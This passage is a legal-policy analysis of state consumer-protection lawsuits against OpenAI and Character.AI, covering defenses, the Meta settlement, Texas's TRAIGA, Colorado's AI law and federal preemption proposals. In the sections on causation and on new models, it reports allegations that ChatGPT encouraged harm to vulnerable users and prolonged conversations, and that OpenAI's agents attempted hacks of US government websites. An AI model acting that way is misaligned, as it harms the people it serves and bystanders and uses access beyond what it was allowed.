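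The age rules also support the defense that users or their parents could have avoided the injury. Florida alleges that a child can enter a false date of birth, or use ChatGPT without an account and never see the terms of service. If so, the defense is weak when the injured user is a young child, and stronger when the user is an adult who kept using a product after it gave them obviously bad advice.

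Causation is probably the states' hardest problem outside the deception claims. After Florida linked ChatGPT to two shootings, OpenAI called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool and said its models had repeatedly encouraged the accused gunmen to seek real-world support, according to Mix 106.3's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who would have hurt themselves or others anyway. Even if chat logs show that ChatGPT encouraged someone, a state can't tell from them how that person would have acted without it. An unfairness claim is somewhat easier than a wrongful-death suit, because a state can rely on harm across many users. The state still needs evidence that the practice caused that harm, and "cognitive decline", which Florida also alleges, will be particularly hard to prove.

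The First Amendment defense depends on whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the 2024 wrongful-death case against Character.AI, a federal judge declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that it was. The free-speech group FIRE asked the judge to allow an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that assembling words into intelligible messages is "the essence of speech", whatever technology produces them. Even if higher courts agree with FIRE, the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, so Arizona's claim about false safety statements should survive. Arizona's objection to medical and legal advice is far more vulnerable to this defense because it targets the content of the answers. Age checks are somewhere between the two in vulnerability, since they regulate access but also keep some people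 from lawful speech.

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so it protects a site that hosts other people's posts. ChatGPT composes its own replies, so the states can argue that OpenAI provided the information itself. OpenAI might respond that the replies draw on users' prompts and other people's writing. That is plausible when ChatGPT quotes a web page, but much less so when it writes a new message to a suicidal teenager. Character.AI has a slightly better argument because its chatbots are customizable, though the company's model still writes the dialogue. Section 230 doesn't help either company much against claims about its own marketing.

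### The Meta precedent

The states have recent reason to think such cases pay. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, according to Associated Press reports in Fortune. The agreement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. Those claims also targeted both design that allegedly hooked minors and public assurances of safety. The law firm that represents Kentucky against Character.AI played a leading role in the social media litigation and in the earlier opioid cases.

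A settlement shows what a defendant will pay to avoid the risk of losing, but this one did not lead an appeals court to approve the theory. The evidence also differs. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the suits against OpenAI currently rely on the same limited set of chat logs and whistleblower accounts. The states will have to use the litigation to get the internal research that would show what OpenAI knew.

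In some respects chatbots are easier targets than social networks. Meta could blame other users for harmful posts, but OpenAI's own product wrote the messages, and a transcript records exactly what it told a child. However, a social feed affects many teenagers in similar ways, which makes harm easier to show with statistics, whereas ChatGPT gives each user a different conversation. ChatGPT's uses in schoolwork and health also give OpenAI more benefits to weigh against the harms. The Meta case is therefore good evidence that states can force a large company to negotiate over child safety, but weak evidence that they can win cases about professional advice or escaped agents.

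### New models, bystanders and catastrophe

On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction against OpenAI that goes far beyond requiring honest advertising. It would stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion also targets ChatGPT's use of first-person language and its attempts to prolong conversations. As evidence, Florida cited several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including attempted hacks of US government websites. It argued that OpenAI's leaders had endorsed such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation. Texas has since asked for a court-appointed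 evaluator who would have to approve any new model.

To grant Florida's request, a judge would have to stretch the UDAP law considerably. The law covers "trade or commerce", which Florida's own complaint defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something of value. A model still in training has not reached any customer. Florida can argue that OpenAI will certainly sell it and that inadequate testing is part of an unfair practice already under way. Even so, the usual remedy would restrict how OpenAI offers the model in Florida, not prevent the company from building it in California. Public support from OpenAI's leaders for slowing down AI does not give a state court the power to stop development in another state.

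These laws are also harder to apply when the people harmed never used the product. The victims of a shooter who consulted ChatGPT were not deceived by its advertising, and neither were the companies that its agents hacked. A state can use those events as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false and seek penalties for misleading customers. But the unfairness test concerns injury to consumers, and a bystander may not count as one. Negligence and public nuisance claims fit these injuries better, which helps explain why Florida and Arkansas included them.

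Catastrophic misuse combines all of these difficulties. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". If someone used a model to help build a biological weapon, most victims would be bystanders, and the user's crime would make it harder to prove that the developer caused the harm. A state might also face the objection from the Rytr reversal that a developer isn't liable merely because others could misuse its tool. If the developer had falsely described its safeguards, a state could sue for deception, perhaps even before anyone was hurt. If it had made no claims about them, the state would need an unfairness theory that no court has yet accepted for AI. Penalties would also do little for the victims; Florida's maximum, for example, is $10,000 for each willful violation.

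### When the defendant fails

The Character.AI case shows that a state may also be unable to collect money from a company that goes bankrupt. On October 14, 40 attorneys general, including Kentucky's, filed a notice in Character Technologies' bankruptcy. Kentucky had asked for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. Bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a consumer-protection suit, but the state must collect any money through the bankruptcy along with other creditors. In a liquidation, penalties rank behind ordinary debts, so Kentucky could win its case and receive no money.

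The private chats up for sale include some about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The states' investigation had found potential consumer-protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General, but had not produced an order binding on a buyer. The attorneys general have reserved the right to challenge any sale or bankruptcy plan. They now have to ask a bankruptcy judge for protections that a completed settlement could already have secured.

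## What would new AI statutes add?

Florida and Texas want courts to order independent checks of OpenAI's new models, although neither state's consumer-protection law expressly requires developers to have them. A new statute could impose that duty directly. Opponents argue that existing law punishes the harms people worry about, and that the burden of testing and reporting in advance outweighs the benefits.

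### The case for relying on existing law

In early 2025, about a dozen states were considering bills on algorithmic discrimination similar to a law Colorado passed in 2024. A business that used AI as a "substantial factor" in a decision about someone's job, loan or insurance would have to write a risk-management plan and an impact assessment. Developers would have to supply information for those documents. Ball (2025) pointed out in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* that consumer-protection and civil-rights law already prohibited algorithmic discrimination. The bills would mainly add a requirement to complete paperwork before anything had gone wrong, and Ball thought the burden of this outweighed the benefit.

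To estimate the cost, Ball used a European think tank's projection that the EU's AI Act would add 5–15%, and at most 17%, to companies' spending on AI. Against that cost, Ball cited a Washington Post survey of police departments that found only eight false arrests due to facial recognition. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the cost estimate predates ChatGPT and concerns a different law, and we can learn little from false arrests about hiring or lending, where a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved.

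Ball's objection that the law was vague was stronger. It is unclear, for example, whether AI is a "substantial factor" when an employer uses ChatGPT to filter résumés and a manager then picks from the shortlist. A Colorado task force met for months and still reported "firm disagreement" on the definition. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also wanted the law changed. In his speech *Towards Effective AI Governance* (2025), he complained that it burdened small companies using AI in low-risk software, when it should have emphasized testing and transparency by developers. In May 2026 Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

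Ball's essay deals only with discrimination bills, so it is not an argument against other AI laws, such as one requiring AI companies to report security incidents. Other writers make a broader claim. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (American Enterprise Institute), argues that a candidate rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause is a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm, and that the law should treat all three alike. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, prefers liability after the fact and warns that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. It cites a projection that the lack of a uniform federal privacy law costs the US economy $98–112 billion a year, though that figure does not measure the cost of AI rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*,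 adds that lawmakers have overreacted to new technology since the printing press, and that the biggest companies tend to shape the resulting rules.

These are good reasons to distrust a hastily drafted statute, but they are less convincing as evidence that existing law is working. Dickinson relies on judges to adapt old principles case by case, but the states' AI cases have so far ended in settlements or are still pending, so judges have had few chances to do so. Lyons observes that companies can test and audit an AI system in ways they cannot test a person, which is as much a reason to require testing as it is to use AI.

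TechFreedom, a think tank, objects that state consumer statutes are themselves a patchwork, so relying on existing law is not necessarily simpler. It points to children's privacy and spam as models, where Congress wrote specific federal rules and let states enforce them.

### What the existing laws leave out

The claim that existing law is enough is partly factual. Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) tried to check it in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* by surveying federal and state law in five areas as of September 2025.

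| Area | What existing law covers | Gaps or open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Biased tenant screening, even if unintended; price-fixing among landlords | Proving an "agreement" when landlords merely follow the same pricing software |
| Employment | Discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability or age, whatever tool the employer uses | Whether workers can see, correct or delete the data that hiring tools use |
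| Insurance | Intentional discrimination; in many states, explanations and human review of denied claims | No duty to test models for accuracy; most states allow discrimination through correlated data |
| Lending | Discrimination; specific reasons for rejections | General consumer laws require no audits or impact assessments |
| Information | Fraud, nonconsensual intimate images, some election deepfakes | Most other false speech, which the First Amendment generally protects |

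Existing law works best where a legislature long ago banned a specific harm, such as discrimination in hiring. Unlike the other gaps, the one in the last row is one a new statute couldn't easily fill. California banned election deepfakes, but a federal judge blocked the law in 2024. Babwah Brennen and colleagues also put the use of AI to make biological or nuclear weapons outside the scope of consumer protection.

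The insurance gap is the clearest example of what a statute could add. Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide 100,000 claims a year and denies 10,000, including 2,000 wrongly. If one in 20 of the wrongly denied customers appeals, the insurer receives 100 justified appeals, but each customer sees only their own case. At the time of the survey, no state required insurers to tell consumers that AI had reviewed a claim.

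An attorney general using a UDAP law would first have to notice the pattern, perhaps from complaints, and then demand the insurer's records. The deception case is simple if the insurer promised that a doctor would review every claim. If it made no such promise, the state would have to argue unfairness. Unpaid claims are a substantial injury, but the insurer would argue that customers could have avoided it by appealing, and that automation keeps premiums down. In Texas, the attorney general can't bring an unfairness claim, and some states' UDAP laws don't apply to insurers. The state might still win, but the model may have been making errors for years before it does.

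Under a statute that required accuracy tests, the insurer would have to run the model on past claims before using it and ask experts to recheck a sample. If they rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen denials, they would find about 200 errors, which would put the true error rate between roughly 17.5% and 22.5%. The state could then act without proving that any particular customer lost money if the insurer skipped the test, hid the result or used the model despite the errors.

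Under such a statute, someone would have to decide what counts as a wrong denial and how many are too many. If 25% of human reviewers' denials are wrong, a model whose denials are wrong 20% of the time is an improvement, and banning it would hurt customers. The law could address this by applying the same test to human decisions, which would also answer Lyons's objection to singling out AI.

### Why advocates want duties in advance

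The best argument for new AI statutes is that enforcement under existing law can be slow. Massachusetts settled with Earnest almost eight years after the lender had stopped using its college default-rate variable. Annual tests might have caught the problem while people were still applying for those loans.

Many attorneys general's offices also lack the technical capacity to keep up with AI, as Frazier (2025) concedes in *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?* Frazier would still rather rely on them than on new statutes, citing Texas's settlement with Pieces as a sign that narrow AI laws are probably unnecessary, and wants legislatures to fund more technical capacity. More staff would speed up investigations but would not supply missing evidence, because a civil investigative demand can obtain a company's test results only if the company ran the tests.

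State legislators behind some of the main bills, including James Maroney of Connecticut and Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, made a more political argument in 2025. Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues wrote in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* that states were filling a gap left by Congress, which had passed "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". They counted 31 states that enacted AI legislation or resolutions in 2024. They also quoted Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who said Congress had neglected new consumer harms and now wanted to stop the states from addressing them.

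The legislators called the costs of regulation trivial for trillion-dollar companies. That is a fair point about Google, but Colorado's original law also covered ordinary employers that bought a hiring tool. Duties that apply before any harm occurs are easier to defend when they fall on the company that built the system and knows how to test it.

### Why Texas passed an AI statute anyway

Texas had already used its consumer-protection law against Pieces when it passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, which took effect on January 1, 2026. An early draft was one of the Colorado-style bills that Ball criticized. The legislature dropped that draft's impact assessments for private companies and instead banned AI built or deployed for certain purposes. A company may not build or deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate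 unlawfully against a protected group. It also may not build a system with the sole intent of violating constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material.

Some of TRAIGA's other provisions do things that no consumer-protection law could. They restrict how government agencies use AI, stop cities from passing their own AI rules and let companies test products in a regulatory "sandbox" that temporarily relaxes some requirements. TRAIGA also imposes a modest duty that applies before any harm occurs, requiring agencies and healthcare providers to tell people when they use AI in dealing with them.

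| | Texas UDAP law | TRAIGA |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The state need not prove it | The state must prove it for the main bans |
| Demands for documents | Whenever the office reasonably believes that an investigation would serve the public interest | After a complaint through the attorney general's website |
| Chance to fix the problem | Stopping the practice does not end the case | 60 days after notice |
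| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $12,000 if the violation was curable, $200,000 if not; up to $40,000 a day if it continues |
| Consumer lawsuits | Allowed | Not allowed |

TRAIGA makes two useful additions to the older law. It covers harmful systems even if nobody lied about them, and it lists the information the attorney general can request, including the type of training data, performance metrics, known limitations and post-release safeguards.

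The intent requirement removes much of what TRAIGA adds. Under TRAIGA, worse results for a protected group are not enough by themselves to prove intent to discriminate, so a case like Earnest's would probably fail. It also would not be easy to show that OpenAI aimed to encourage suicide, rather than that it released a chatbot that sometimes did. TRAIGA had been in force for almost ten months when Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026, but neither of the state's two counts relied on it. This suggests that a new AI statute can be less useful to an attorney general than the older law.

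### Why attorneys general oppose a federal ban

In May 2025, 40 attorneys general urged Congress to reject a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Congress dropped the proposal, but when the idea returned that November, 36 attorneys general signed another letter against it. The signatories included the attorneys general of Massachusetts, Oregon, California, New Jersey and Connecticut, who have all published guidance on how existing law covers AI. Their opposition to a ban is consistent with that guidance, in which they state that existing law applies to AI without claiming that it is sufficient.

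They also had reason to worry about existing laws. The first proposal would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models". Supporters could read that as covering only AI-specific laws. Weiser worried that companies would read it more broadly and claim that any use of AI was exempt, even from general laws. He and many other attorneys general also thought the proposal's ten-year term was far too long.

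The November letter also defended a list of newer state laws, according to NAAG, the attorneys general's national association. Some states restrict deepfakes or software that sets rents, and some require companies to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI. Most of the 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions and require companies to assess the risks. UDAP laws do not provide that opt-out or require risk assessments. The attorneys general of Texas, Florida and Kentucky did not sign the letter, but that doesn't mean they favored a ban, and all three have since sued AI companies.

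Later proposals tried to protect general laws explicitly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that states would lose little under a test that blocks a law only if its "primary purpose" is to regulate AI. An ordinary ban on deception would clearly survive. A 2024 Illinois law is harder to classify. It amended the state's UDAP statute to stop lenders from using predictive analytics that tie risk to a borrower's race or ZIP code, so its primary purpose could be seen as either regulating AI or preventing discrimination. Cato acknowledges this problem and suggests that Congress clarify that a state can update a general law to cover AI without having it blocked.

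### Where preemption stands

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI statutes. In December 2025, however, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, replied that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

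In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The statement was only a proposal. Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department challenging the earlier version.

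Congress's bills matter more than the states' because Congress can preempt state law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would not have blocked state laws on the use of AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have blocked a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal".

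The sponsors then narrowed the preemption and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with support from the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to Capitol Releases. The bill shows how much a statute on advanced AI could add to an attorney general's powers. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside assessors, who would report at least every six months. State attorneys general could opt in to receive these reports, which no attorney general gets under a UDAP law. They could also sue for up to $1 million per violation per day.

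In exchange, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This restriction targets frontier-safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States would keep their laws on minors, their rules for businesses that merely use AI, and general laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers".

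Most of the states' claims against OpenAI should survive under that wording, since UDAP laws do not single out AI developers. The remedies are less secure because the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would also block any state "order" that imposes new duties on developers in the three areas. Texas wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve OpenAI's new models. OpenAI could argue that such an injunction amounts to an outside audit, and that it targets an AI developer even though the underlying law does not. Texas could answer that a court enforcing a general law creates no new obligation. The bill does not clearly resolve this, but Congress could by adding a sentence about court remedies.

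House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. That would answer many of the states' objections, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, which is hard if a state law is stricter on audits but looser on reporting. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the sponsors are rewriting the bill to protect stronger state rules.
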